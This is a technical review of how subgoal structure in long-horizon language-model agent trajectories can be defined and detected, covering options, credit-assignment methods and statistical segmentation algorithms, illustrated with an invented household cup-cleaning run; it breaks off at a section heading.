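# Subgoal structure in the behaviour of long-horizon language-model agents, and how to detect it

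## Agent trajectories, subgoals and the claim to be tested

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in an environment such as a website, a code repository or a simulated house. The model reads a text description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is over or it has used up its budget of actions. Long tasks take dozens or hundreds of actions. People who read the record usually find that consecutive actions fall into groups, each serving one aim, such as finding an object. Some recent training methods build on this pattern, but it is not clear whether the groups come from the agent, the structure of its task, or the reader's interpretation.

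### Turns and trajectories

These agents typically interleave thoughts, actions and observations, a format that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). An action is a command that the environment can execute, such as "go to countertop 1", and an observation is the text that the environment returns. A thought is free text that the model writes. It doesn't change the environment or produce an observation, but it stays in the context, which is the text that the model reads before it writes more. Formally, *ReAct* expands the agent's set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all of language.

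A turn is one step of this loop, in which the agent reads an observation and issues one action. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with every observation and action in order. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that serves the final task and usually takes several turns. A trajectory need not include the purpose of each action, so the reader has to infer any subgoal that the agent didn't write down.

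Agents sometimes write down their subgoals, but the prompt may be the reason. For their household tasks, Yao and colleagues gave the model example trajectories in which people had added thoughts that split up the goal, noted when a subgoal was complete and chose the next one. The model could copy this pattern. The prompt template for the ordinary agents in *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains no worked examples and only asks the model to reason step by step and then pick an admissible action.

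A written subgoal also does not necessarily steer the agent. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the model completed 71% of household tasks with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best prompt that did not. They saw the version without thoughts fail to split goals up or lose track of the situation. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the format's performance to the close similarity between the example problems and the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the specific content of the thoughts.

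### A household run

The task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet" comes from Peng and colleagues, who report that successful runs of trained agents divide into stretches that each serve one subgoal. The run below is an invented example that omits the agent's thoughts and shortens the observations.

| Turn | Action | Result | Subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to cabinet 1 | the cabinet is closed | find and take the cup |
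| 2 | open cabinet 1 | it is empty | find and take the cup |
| 3 | close cabinet 1 | it closes | find and take the cup |
| 4 | go to countertop 1 | a cup and a fork are there | find and take the cup |
| 5 | take cup 1 | the agent holds the cup | find and take the cup |
| 6 | go to sinkbasin 1 | a sponge is there | clean the cup |
| 7 | check inventory | the agent is carrying cup 1 | clean the cup |
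| 8 | clean cup 1 | the cup is clean | clean the cup |
| 9 | go to cabinet 1 | the cabinet is closed | put the cup away |
| 10 | put cup 1 in cabinet 1 | nothing happens | put the cup away |
| 11 | open cabinet 1 | it is empty | put the cup away |
| 12 | put cup 1 in cabinet 1 | the cup is in the cabinet | put the cup away |

A segment is a run of consecutive turns that serve the same subgoal, and a boundary is the point where one segment ends and the next begins. This run has three segments, with boundaries after turns 5 and 8.

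Other divisions are just as defensible. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) includes a rule-based expert for tasks of this kind, which divides heating an object into six subgoals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the place where it belongs, and put it there. Applying the same scheme to the cup adds boundaries after turns 4, 7 and 11. The two divisions differ in granularity, which is the number of segments a trajectory is divided into, and the run itself gives no reason to prefer three segments to six.

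A milestone is an observable change in the environment that shows a subgoal has been achieved. Here the milestones are the cup in the agent's hand at turn 5, the clean cup at turn 8 and the cup in the cabinet at turn 12. Both boundaries come directly after a milestone, but an agent can also cross a boundary without reaching one, if it gives up on one subgoal and turns to another. A declared boundary is one that the agent itself announces while it works, for instance because its output format includes a field for the current subgoal.

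### Three claims that are easily confused

"The run has subgoal structure" can mean that the task has parts (the task claim), that the behaviour falls into segments (the behaviour claim), or that the model represents subgoals internally (the representation claim). The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third, so each needs its own kind of evidence.

The task claim concerns only the environment, so we can check it by reading the environment's rules, without running an agent. The claim is true by construction for the household games that Shridhar and colleagues built from explicit facts (the mug is in the microwave, the microwave is closed) and rules for how each command changes them. Their description of the cleaning tasks lists the parts: find the object, pick it up, go to a sink, wash it, find the right location, and put it there.

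The behaviour claim is that the turns between two boundaries in a trajectory belong together in some way that turns on opposite sides of a boundary do not. Supporting it requires a way to find boundaries without starting from the list of task parts, and a comparison with the trajectories that an agent without subgoals would produce on the same task.

That comparison matters because a forced order is enough to produce segments. An agent that picks commands at random until it happens to succeed still cannot wash a cup before finding one, and the task is not complete until a clean cup is in the cabinet. So in every successful run, the agent takes a cup, washes it and puts it away, in that order. A labeller who looks for those events will find three stretches, even though the agent had no aims. Studying only successful runs makes this worse, because it discards the attempts that did not follow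 the order. The environment's replies also reveal the segments, since someone could place both boundaries by reading only the results in the table, without seeing the actions.

Structure that comes from the agent can show only in the turns where the task leaves it a choice. After picking up the cup, the random agent would open drawers and visit the fridge, whereas the agent in the example goes straight to the sink. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any efficient agent would go to the sink next, whatever its internal process. A better test would be a task with two independent errands, such as washing a cup and sorting some papers on the same table, where switching between them takes no extra steps. An agent that still finished one errand before starting the other would show a grouping that the rules of the task do not explain.

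The representation claim requires evidence from inside the model. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a given property from the model's internal activations. If the current subgoal is obvious from the latest observation, a probe that predicts it is weak evidence, so the probe has to outperform a classifier that sees only the text. Even then, it shows only that the activations contain information about the subgoal. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the activations and checking whether the actions change accordingly.

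Psychologists have argued for decades over inferring representations from behaviour. The neurophysiologist Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951 that the same action occurs in many contexts, so the last action alone cannot determine the next one. In turns 1 and 9 of the example, the agent issues the same command and gets the same reply, but it should look for a cup after turn 1 and put one away after turn 9. Lashley concluded that the actor needs some broader representation of context, and many later models represented that context as a hierarchy of units, with one for "make coffee", one for "add sugar" and so on.

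Botvinick and Plaut (2002), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a recurrent network with no built-in hierarchy on the task of making coffee. The network's internal state carried over from one step to the next, and no unit represented a subtask. It still handled the sequence flexibly, and mild damage to its internal state produced errors like the slips that distracted people make. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical Schemas and Goals in the Control of Sequential Behavior*, responded with their own simulations and argued that explicit goal representations with a causal role are needed. Botvinick and Plaut replied in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that the critique had mistaken superficial implementation details for fundamental issues.

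Whichever side was right about people, the coffee network shows that hierarchically organised behaviour does not require a separate internal element for each subgoal. It also shows that "represents a subgoal" has a weak reading, in which the subgoal can be decoded from the internal state, and a strong reading, in which the subgoal has its own element. The network encoded context over several time-scales in a single internal state, so a probe might well have found the current subtask there.

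### Options

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has an exact notion of a course of action that runs for several steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call it an option and define it by three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs
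- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there

For example, "clean the cup" can be an option. It can start in any state where the agent holds a dirty cup, its policy takes the agent to the sink to wash the cup, and β equals 1 once the cup is clean. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

An agent can then have a policy over options, μ, which picks an option, lets it run until it stops, and picks another. Sutton and colleagues note that any such μ also determines an ordinary policy over single actions, flat(μ). This flat policy usually depends on more than the current state, because its next action depends on which option is running, and that depends on earlier events. A language model reads at least the recent part of its history at every turn, so it could produce much the same actions as an agent with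 options without containing anything that corresponds to an option. Options therefore give a precise definition of a segment, but not a way to observe segments from outside the agent.

They are not necessary for good performance either. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), notes that an optimal policy can always be written in single actions, and that a fixed set of options may even rule that policy out. A suitable division into subtasks can speed up learning by helping an agent explore, reuse skills, and work out which of its decisions mattered. A badly matched one slows learning down. According to the survey, it is still unclear what makes such a structure good.

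### Learning from a final reward

In many agent tasks the only reward comes at the end, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each action contributed to that outcome. In the cup run, turn 4 was essential, turn 7 was idle and turn 10 was a mistake, but the final reward of 1 does not distinguish between them. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that household runs can last 50 turns and fill more than 20,000 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes).

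The usual tool is the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from the same state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected total of future rewards after taking action a in state s, and V is the same expectation before an action is chosen. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Three methods recur in the research on agents, differing mainly in how they estimate the advantage.

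PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second model, the critic, to estimate V. PPO also clips each update so that a single batch of experience cannot change an action's probability very much.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) runs the same task several times and, without using a critic, scores each trajectory by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in a trajectory gets that trajectory's score, including the useless attempt at turn 10.

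GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation), the method of Feng and colleagues, keeps this score and adds a local one. It finds states that recur within or across the attempts and compares the actions taken from them, giving less weight to later rewards. The cabinet is closed at both turns 10 and 11, so "put" and "open" fall into one group, and "open" scores higher because success follows sooner. In the notation of *State2State* (2026), the total score is A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ, where Aᴱ scores the whole attempt, Aˢ scores the single step and ω is the weight on the step score. Feng and colleagues report gains over GRPO of more than 12% on household tasks and 9% on shopping tasks.

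None of these formulas contains a subgoal. With a plain action format, they produce a flat agent, which learns to choose an action each turn and has no separate representation of a subgoal. If its behaviour nevertheless divides into subgoal segments, the structure is implicit, meaning that neither the agent's format nor its training objective required it. In an explicit hierarchy, by contrast, the agent must state a subgoal and decide at every turn whether to keep it.

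### The test environments

Four environments supply most of the evidence, and they differ in how strictly they fix the order of work.

ALFWorld, the source of the cup example, is a text-based simulation of household chores with six types of task. Shridhar and colleagues provide 3,553 training tasks and another 134 in rooms that do not appear in training. Most of the tasks require steps to be done in a particular order, which makes ALFWorld convenient for studying subgoals but makes it hard to show that the subgoals come from the agent rather than from the task.

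WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy an item that matches a written request. Runs are short (Peng and colleagues allow 15 turns), and the agent can make some choices, such as colour and size, in either order.

ScienceWorld is a text simulation of primary-school science in which an agent may have to boil a substance or test whether an object conducts electricity. It awards partial scores for intermediate steps, so the environment includes its designers' view of the subgoals.

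SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. The agent has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. It may read, edit and run the code in almost any order and any number of times.

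## Statistical definitions of a segment and the algorithms built on them

The cup run has 12 turns and therefore 11 gaps between turns, each of which may or may not be a segment boundary. That gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible segmentations. An algorithm that doesn't start from a list of the task's parts needs a rule for choosing one segmentation, and that rule is in effect its definition of a segment.

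Researchers have built algorithms on four statistical definitions of a segment. The likelihood definition treats a segment as a stretch of actions that a single hidden subgoal explains. The compression definition treats segments as the reusable pieces that give the shortest description of the behaviour. The prediction-error definition puts a boundary where the next action becomes hard to predict, and the usefulness definition puts boundaries where they most help a simpler policy reproduce the actions. All four require only recorded behaviour, unlike the metacontroller, a separate network that finds switches in a model's activations. The systems from before 2025 ran on grid worlds, puzzles, simulated robots and simple dialogues. They are now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods still use their definitions.

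### Likelihood

The likelihood definition starts from an account of how the behaviour arose. The agent adopts a subgoal z, acts on it for several turns, and then adopts another. An observer sees the states s and the actions a, but not the subgoals or the boundaries. For any guess at both, the probability of the recorded actions is

P(actions | states, boundaries, subgoals) = ∏ᵢ ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, zᵢ)

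where i runs over the segments, t runs over the turns in segment i, and π(a | s, z) is the probability of action a in state s for an agent pursuing z. A good segmentation makes this product large. In the cup run, walking to the sink at turn 6 is an odd move for an agent still looking for a cup and an obvious one for an agent that wants to clean it, so a boundary before turn 6 raises the product.

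In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action with a Bayesian Nonparametric Subgoal Model*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016) used this idea to model how people work out each other's plans. They assumed that a person heading for subgoal g picks actions with probability proportional to exp(b·Q_g(s, a)), where Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a in state s for reaching g, and b sets how reliably the person picks the best action. In their experiment, 29 adults looked at the paths of workers crossing a warehouse. Each worker had a list of one to three items to deliver and could also pick up others that required no extra steps, so passing an item did not prove that it was on the list. For each of 22 jobs, the participants saw eight paths and judged how many lists the paths came from and what each list contained.

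The model must also work without a fixed number of lists. It uses a Dirichlet process, a prior under which a path shares an existing list with probability proportional to the number of paths that already have it, and gets a new list with probability proportional to a small constant. Gibbs sampling then reassigns the paths one at a time, over 5,000 rounds, with probabilities that combine this prior with the likelihood. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.973 with the participants' answers, compared with 0.644 for a version that treated every path separately.

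In one job, every path was an efficient route to the destination, so no single path gave direct evidence of a subgoal. Both the people and the model still inferred that one list held item 1 and another held item 3, because the workers passed those items too regularly for coincidence. Many runs can reveal a subgoal that one efficient run would not. This works only where the task leaves the item optional, and a cleaning task requires the sink. The correlation measures agreement with human observers, so it is evidence about how people infer subgoals, not about whether an agent has them.

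The warehouse model has to calculate Q_g for every possible subgoal, which is easy on a small grid and hopeless in a code repository. Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Subgoal Discovery for Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning*, used neural networks instead. Their data were successful conversations in which an agent booked a trip for a user, and the subgoals they looked for were "hub" states, which successful conversations often pass through even if they differ in between. Their method, the Subgoal Discovery Network, works as follows:

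1. One recurrent network reads everything that has happened so far and produces a starting vector for the next segment, built from a small table with one entry per subgoal.
2. A second recurrent network starts from that vector and predicts one state after another until it outputs an end symbol. Multiplying its predictions gives p(i, t), the probability of a segment that runs from state i to state t.
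3. Let L_m(t) be the probability of everything up to state t when it is divided into m segments. The last segment must start at some earlier state i, so L_m(t) = Σᵢ L_{m−1}(i) · p(i, t), with L₀ equal to 1 at the start of the run and 0 everywhere else.
4. Adding up L_m for the whole run, for every m up to a chosen limit S, gives the probability of the run over all permitted segmentations. Training adjusts both networks to raise it.
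5. In use, a subgoal ends when the probability of the end symbol reaches a chosen threshold.

Step 3 needs one probability for each stretch of consecutive turns and avoids listing every segmentation. A 12-turn run has 2,048 segmentations but only 78 such stretches. The amount of computation grows with S·T², where T is the number of turns in the run.

An agent that learned with the discovered subgoals did about as well as one with human-defined subgoals, and significantly better than a flat agent, with both simulated and real users. Tang and colleagues also found that the subgoals were often comprehensible. But the conversations came from a rule-based agent that a domain expert had written, so the network may have recovered the expert's plan. A forced order of steps would also produce hub states. Some later training methods make the stronger assumption that the future depends only on the milestone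 reached.

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied the likelihood definition to demonstrations that include actions. It added a Poisson prior with a chosen mean on segment length, to keep the model from cutting after every step or not at all. On a simulated two-joint arm that had to touch three targets in order, the model recovered the exact boundaries with 62.0% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99.5% when the correct subgoal labels were also supplied during training. The network could therefore represent the right boundaries, but training on the likelihood did not reliably find them. In a grid world, the model reliably found the boundaries of pick-up tasks, but its codes grouped segments mostly by location rather than by the object type that defined each task.

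Kipf and colleagues also gave the model the correct number of segments. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) criticises the need to supply this number, because it should be treated as unknown.

### Why the data do not fix the number of segments

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Options via Compression* that many segmentations can maximise the likelihood equally well. A sufficiently flexible model can reproduce the data perfectly with one skill (roughly, an option) for each action or one for each whole trajectory.

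They demonstrated this on sequences made of three repeating patterns (three yellow frames, three blue frames and three green frames). A method that only maximised likelihood had a boundary F1 score of 0.82, while their own method, which also penalises long descriptions, scored 0.91. F1 combines the share of reported boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. The two methods fitted the data almost equally well, so nobody could have used the fit to determine which boundaries were right.

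Misfit can be measured in bits, as −log₂ of the probability of the actions under the best segmentation with a given number of segments, so each extra bit halves that probability. In an invented example based on the cup run, the misfit is 24 bits with one segment, 12 with three and 9 with six. More segments nearly always fit better because each can have its own subgoal, so a penalty for each segment is needed to stop the count from growing.

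| Segments | Fit cost | Total at 0.5 bits per segment | Total at 2 bits per segment | Total at 8 bits per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.5 | 26 | **32** |
| 3 | 12 | 13.5 | **18** | 36 |
| 6 | 9 | **12** | 21 | 57 |

For the same trajectory, a penalty of 2 bits per segment produces three segments, 0.5 bits produces six, and 8 bits produces one. A 2-bit penalty amounts to assuming in advance that each additional segment makes a segmentation four times less likely, and nothing in the run can show whether that assumption is correct.

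The choice isn't completely arbitrary, because three segments score best with any penalty between 1 and 6 bits. A result that holds over such a wide range is more credible than one that needs a precise setting. But the fit depends on the model of the actions, and a better model might fit the whole run almost as well with one segment.

The same arithmetic suggests a test of the behaviour claim. At 2 bits per segment, dividing the run into three saves 8 bits compared with leaving it whole. If the saving is just as large on a random agent's successful runs, it is due to the task rather than the agent's behaviour.

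### Compression

The compression definition is an attempt to derive the penalty for adding a segment from the data. It uses the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model is the one that gives the shortest complete description of the data, counting the model itself: L(data) = L(data | model) + L(model). A pattern counts as a segment if it recurs often enough that defining it once and referring to it by name makes the total description shorter than writing it out each time.

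Jiang and colleagues call their method LOVE. It minimises

code length = n × H(z)

where n is the average number of skills per trajectory and H(z) is the entropy of the skills, the average number of bits needed to name one. A second condition requires the likelihood to stay above a set level, since otherwise the cheapest description would be an empty one.

Suppose that 1,024 household runs each consist of three segments, drawn from four equally common skills. Naming a skill takes 2 bits, so encoding a run takes 6. If each run had its own skill, it would need only one name, but picking that skill out of 1,024 would take 10 bits. Naming every command separately would take 3 bits per command if there were eight equally common commands, or 36 bits for a 12-turn run. Both degenerate solutions that likelihood allows therefore require more bits than the reusable skills.

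The main experiment used 2,000 computer-generated demonstrations of an agent collecting three objects on a grid, where the natural boundaries fall after each pick-up. LOVE found these boundaries with an F1 score of 0.92. Two likelihood methods scored 0.32 because they put a boundary after nearly every action, and forcing their skills to last at least three steps raised this only to 0.35 and 0.36. When the task grew to five objects with a reward only at the end, agents with LOVE's skills earned high returns and all the others earned nothing.

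These demonstrations were shortest paths without mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues describe noisy data as an open challenge. Their method also omits the formula's second term, the length of the model, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. In a few of the colour experiments, the method produced a code shorter than the theoretical best because it reproduced the data imperfectly.

An earlier result explains why short descriptions and useful subgoals should go together. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, considered an agent that faces a set of tasks in an unpredictable order and asked which stock of subtasks would serve it best. They scored each possible hierarchy by its model evidence:

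P(behaviour | hierarchy) = Σ P(behaviour | policy) · P(policy | hierarchy)

The sum covers every policy the agent could form from its subtasks, and "behaviour" means the optimal solutions to all the tasks. The hierarchy with the highest evidence provably needs the fewest trial-and-error attempts to find a solution, measured by the geometric mean, and gives the shortest code for the solutions. In a building made up of rooms, the best subgoals were the doorways. An agent whose subtasks led into the corners learned much more slowly than an agent with no subtasks.

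This optimum is defined for a set of tasks rather than a single trajectory, so the best boundaries for the same walk through the building could change if the agent's other tasks were different. Solway and colleagues also start from the optimal solutions and a map of the environment, so their method identifies how a task ought to be divided, which is the task claim. Separately, their four experiments suggest that human learners do find these divisions.

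How much a short description helps depends on the environment. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) connects LOVE's objective to a measure of how incompressible an environment's solutions are. In a simple walking task that scored 0 on this measure, learning with LOVE's skills took less than 0.001% of the experience needed without them. With a small Rubik's cube, which scored 0.81, it took 73%. The percentage also rose with the score across the two environments in between, though four environments is a small sample.

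Compression separates two pieces of behaviour only if they recur in different combinations, which is a particular weakness on tasks like those in ALFWorld. If the agent found a cup, cleaned it and put it away in the same way in every run, the shortest code would treat the whole sequence as one unit. Cleaning becomes a separate piece once the collection includes runs in which the agent heats or cools the object instead. The boundaries therefore depend on which other runs are in the collection, as well as on the agent.

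### Prediction error

The third definition comes from event segmentation theory in psychology, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007. The theory holds that people follow an activity using an event model, a stable representation of the current situation that generates predictions. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* gives the example of serving coffee. The event model helps an observer predict that the guest will pick up the cup, but it stops being helpful once the guest has it. According to the theory, prediction errors then rise, and the observer replaces the event model and experiences this as a boundary.

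It is unclear whether people use prediction error to segment events. *Prediction error is out of context* describes four experiments that separated prediction error from a rival explanation, the change from one stable context to another. A rule change that lasted for several items produced stronger segmentation than a brief one, although both were unexpected. In another experiment, segmentation was just as strong when a counter told participants how many items remained before the change. It is also unclear which kind of surprise matters. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which boundaries followed abrupt shifts in an observer's beliefs more closely than they followed the improbability of what had just happened.

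Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations*, turned the theory into an algorithm and applied it to about 1,000 hours of people playing the video game Minecraft. Their Skill Boundary Detection needs a model that predicts a player's next action from the preceding frames without knowing what the player is trying to do. They used an existing one that other researchers had trained on a large collection of gameplay videos. The algorithm then goes through a recording step by step:

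1. Calculate the loss, −log P(aₜ | observations since the last boundary), which is high when the player's actual action was improbable.
2. Compare it with the mean loss since the last boundary.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold called GAP, mark a boundary. Optionally, also mark one where the game's log shows that an event such as chopping down a tree has just finished.
4. After a boundary, clear the model's memory and the list of losses, and continue.

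A theorem shows that this works under three assumptions. First, the probability of switching skills at any step is below 1/K. Second, the current skill gives its own actions a probability above c, except in a small fraction δ of cases. Third, the first action after a switch is improbable under the old skill, which gives it less than m/2 times the geometric mean probability of the earlier actions in the segment.

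Let r be the predictor's probability for the latest action divided by the geometric mean of its probabilities for the earlier actions. Without a switch, r exceeds c(K−1)/K with probability at least 1 − δ. After a switch, r is below Km/(2(K−1)) + 1/(c(K−1)) with probability at least 1 − tδ, where t is the number of steps in the segment so far. If K = 100, c = 0.5 and m = 0.2, these bounds are about 0.50 and 0.12, so any threshold between them separates the two cases.

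The third assumption, that a switch brings a surprising action, is the most important. Deng and colleagues accept that a player can also change aims without a surprising action, and consider these changes inherently hard to identify. The second guarantee also weakens as a segment grows, and with δ = 0.01 it no longer guarantees anything after 100 steps.

To test the segments, they retrained two existing Minecraft agents on them. One had originally learned from clips of exactly 128 frames, the other from clips of random length between 15 and 200 frames. Over 12 basic skills, performance rose by an average of 63.7% for the first and 52.1% for the second. Two larger agents, which combine a controller of this kind with a planner, improved by 11.3% and 20.8% on long tasks. These figures are average relative gains, which can make small differences look big. For the agent with the 11.3% gain, success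 rose from 95% to 96% on wooden items, from 44% to 55% on food, from 82% to 90% on stone items and from 32% to 35% on iron items.

A further comparison, with the first agent, tested the two sources of boundaries separately and together. The average score was 64.2 with fixed-length clips, 87.4 with boundaries from the game's log, 91.8 with boundaries from prediction error and 93.3 with both. Prediction error did slightly better than the log and doesn't require a list of known events. These results show that the segments are good training material, but they don't measure whether the boundaries fall where the players changed their aims. The method was also unstable in fights, where it often produced many short segments.

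Kipf and colleagues tested prediction error as a baseline in their robot-arm experiment. It recovered the segment boundaries with 24.8% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for their likelihood method. Their predictor was a small network trained for the purpose, so a stronger one might do better.

The cup run shows a more basic difficulty. A predictor trained on many cleaning tasks would assign a high probability to the sink right after the cup, so the loss might not jump at turn 6. The search would be harder to predict, because the earlier turns don't indicate which cabinet the agent will open next. The method could then put boundaries inside the search and miss the one at its end.

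### Usefulness to a low-level policy

The fourth definition judges a segmentation by what another policy can do with it. Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023), in *Hierarchical Imitation Learning with Vector Quantized Models*, treat the placing of boundaries as a reinforcement-learning problem of its own. A network called the detector starts at the first state of a demonstration and picks one of the next few states as the subgoal g. It receives the reward

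R = Σ log π(a | s, g) − α

where the sum covers the actions between the two states and π is a low-level policy that sees the current state and the subgoal. The detector then moves to g and picks again, until the demonstration ends. Over a whole run, it learns to maximise the predictability of the actions minus α for every segment. Meanwhile, the low-level policy learns to imitate the actions, given the subgoals that the detector has chosen.

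This has the same form as the worked example, with α as the penalty per segment, except that the subgoal is an actual later state of the run instead of a hidden label. A boundary is good if knowing the state at that point makes it easy to work out how the agent got there. The best segmentation therefore depends on the learner. If a stronger policy could reproduce the whole cup run from its final state, it would need no intermediate subgoals, and the best segmentation would have one segment.

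Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of puzzle, using a second, vector-quantised model to propose subgoals and a search algorithm to link them. They compared it with the same system trained on subgoals taken at fixed intervals. When the search could examine only 100 subgoals, the detector's boundaries gave better results on all four. For example, the system solved 88.5% of Sokoban (box-pushing) puzzles with the detector's boundaries and 77.7% with fixed intervals, and 89.8% and 68.0% of sliding-tile puzzles, respectively.

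With unlimited search the advantage mostly disappeared. Fixed intervals solved 99.0% of the Sokoban puzzles against 97.5% for the other version, and the two tied on sliding tiles and route planning. The exception was a game of keys and locks, at 55.7% against 20.1%, but there the search exploited errors in a learned model of the game. When both versions used the true rules and could examine 100 subgoals, they solved 99.6% and 99.1%. Good boundaries reduced the search needed in these puzzles but were rarely necessary to solve them.

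### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the older systems needed a record of the actions and produced a single level of segments. Deng and colleagues could also use videos without recorded actions, because a separate model can infer the key presses from the images. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither recorded nor inferred actions and adds levels above the segments.

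HiSD first assigns each video frame to one of K skills. It minimises the sum of three penalties: one for frames that look unlike the other frames of their skill, one for neighbouring frames with different skills, and one for uneven overall use of the skills. The second penalty discourages very short segments. HiSD then writes each run as a string of skills and gives all the strings to Sequitur, a 1997 grammar-building algorithm. Whenever a pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, Sequitur replaces it with a new symbol, and it removes any new symbol that is used only once. If "collect wood, build workbench" recurs, it becomes a unit, which can become part of a larger unit. The result is a tree for each run, with skills at the bottom and longer routines above them.

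Harvey and colleagues compared HiSD with two older methods, CompILE and OMPN, in Minecraft and in Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game. They scored each method by the overlap between its segments and the reference segments, as a share of the two combined. When the task was to make a stone pickaxe in a fixed order, HiSD scored 66%, CompILE 45% and OMPN 30%. In Minecraft, with the skills grouped into 14 categories, HiSD scored 38%, CompILE 6% and OMPN 14%. The older methods did better on the simplest task, collecting wood and stone, where they scored 76% and 75% and HiSD scored 63%. They also received more help, including the correct order of the subtasks.

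The reference segments came from changes in the player's inventory and from interaction logs, so these scores mostly measure agreement with milestones. Detecting a player's change of aim would not improve the scores if the change left no trace in the game.

The upper levels were less reliable. For the fixed-order pickaxe task, the reference segments gave one tree for all 500 runs, whereas HiSD produced 36 and OMPN 500. In Minecraft, the reference segments gave 151 trees for the 500 runs, whereas HiSD produced a different tree for each run. Sequitur looks for exact repetitions, so a single stray segment between "collect wood" and "build workbench" hides the pattern. HiSD also needs someone to set K, the maximum number of skills, although its results worsen only gradually if K is too high.

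Working without action labels is less of an advantage for language-model agents than for video, because an agent's trajectory already records every action. Levels above the segments are more relevant, because they would let us keep both the three-part and the six-part division of the cup run.

### Trials on language-model agents

Researchers began to run some of these methods on language-model agents in 2026. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, used compression on ALFWorld, a text-based cooking game and a number puzzle. They first convert each action into one of a few types, such as "explore" or "take", by a fixed rule based on its verb. Then they build a dictionary of recurring phrases by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges frequent neighbours into a single symbol. The best dictionary minimises

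(bits to store the dictionary ÷ number of successful runs) + average number of phrases per run × log₂(dictionary size)

and an exact search finds the smallest number of phrases that covers each run.

They also used this number in training, where a successful attempt earns its reward minus a penalty proportional to the number of phrases, so the agent learns to succeed in ways that reuse familiar patterns. This improved success on all three kinds of task compared with GRPO and with a version that penalised the number of turns instead. The experiments tested whether compressible behaviour generalises better, but did not test whether the phrases are subgoals. The method uses only successful runs, so the phrases in ALFWorld may come from the order of steps the task requires. Since training rewards the repeated patterns, they are also no longer implicit structure.

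*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) ran byte-pair encoding on ten coding agents' attempts at SWE-bench problems, without changing the agents. A classifier given only the resulting patterns identified the correct agent for 85.7% of new trajectories, against 11.1% by chance. The agents worked on problems from the same benchmark, so the patterns can't come from the tasks alone. But some come from the software around the model, and a pattern such as reading several files in a row is not necessarily a subgoal.

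Here too, the granularity was chosen for a purpose. Oderinwale used a vocabulary of 192 patterns because it scored highest for matching patterns to agents, though sizes from 128 to 256 gave similar results. A different set of patterns might match subgoals better. Compression is also weak on repetitive work. Agentless, one of the ten systems, follows a fixed procedure, and the encoding reduced its runs, which averaged 13 steps, to a single pattern with no boundary inside.

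*AutoSpec* (2026), a study of software development with machine-checked proofs, also uses a likelihood method. It fits a hidden Markov model to the tool calls of eight agents. Such a model assumes that the agent is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next action and the next state. The study used five states and sorted the calls into five types, such as reading, writing and building. The state dominated by reading accounted for 16% of the calls of Claude Opus 5.5 and 53% of those of GLM 5.3. These states are kinds of activity, so an agent that reads one file to find a fault and another to check its repair would be in the same state both times, even though its subgoal has changed.

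Other methods ask a language model for the boundaries instead of computing them from statistics. *Subgoal-aware Memory Graph for GUI Agent* (2026) gives a model the full sequence of an agent's actions and uses the boundaries it returns. This approach can draw on the meaning of the actions, which byte-pair encoding ignores, but it leaves the definition of a segment to the model. Oderinwale found almost no agreement between model families prompted to classify coding trajectories, so the boundaries could depend heavily on which model is used.

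The prediction-error and usefulness definitions do not seem to have been tested in a comparable way on language-model agents. Prediction error is easy to compute, since a language model already assigns a probability to each action it writes. But Deng and colleagues' method needs a predictor that isn't given the current aim, and an agent's thoughts often state it. Once the agent has written "now I need to clean the cup", going to the sink is easy to predict. A test would have to hide the thoughts from the predictor, or look for the jump in prediction error in the thoughts themselves.

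## What recorded agent trajectories show when they are labelled

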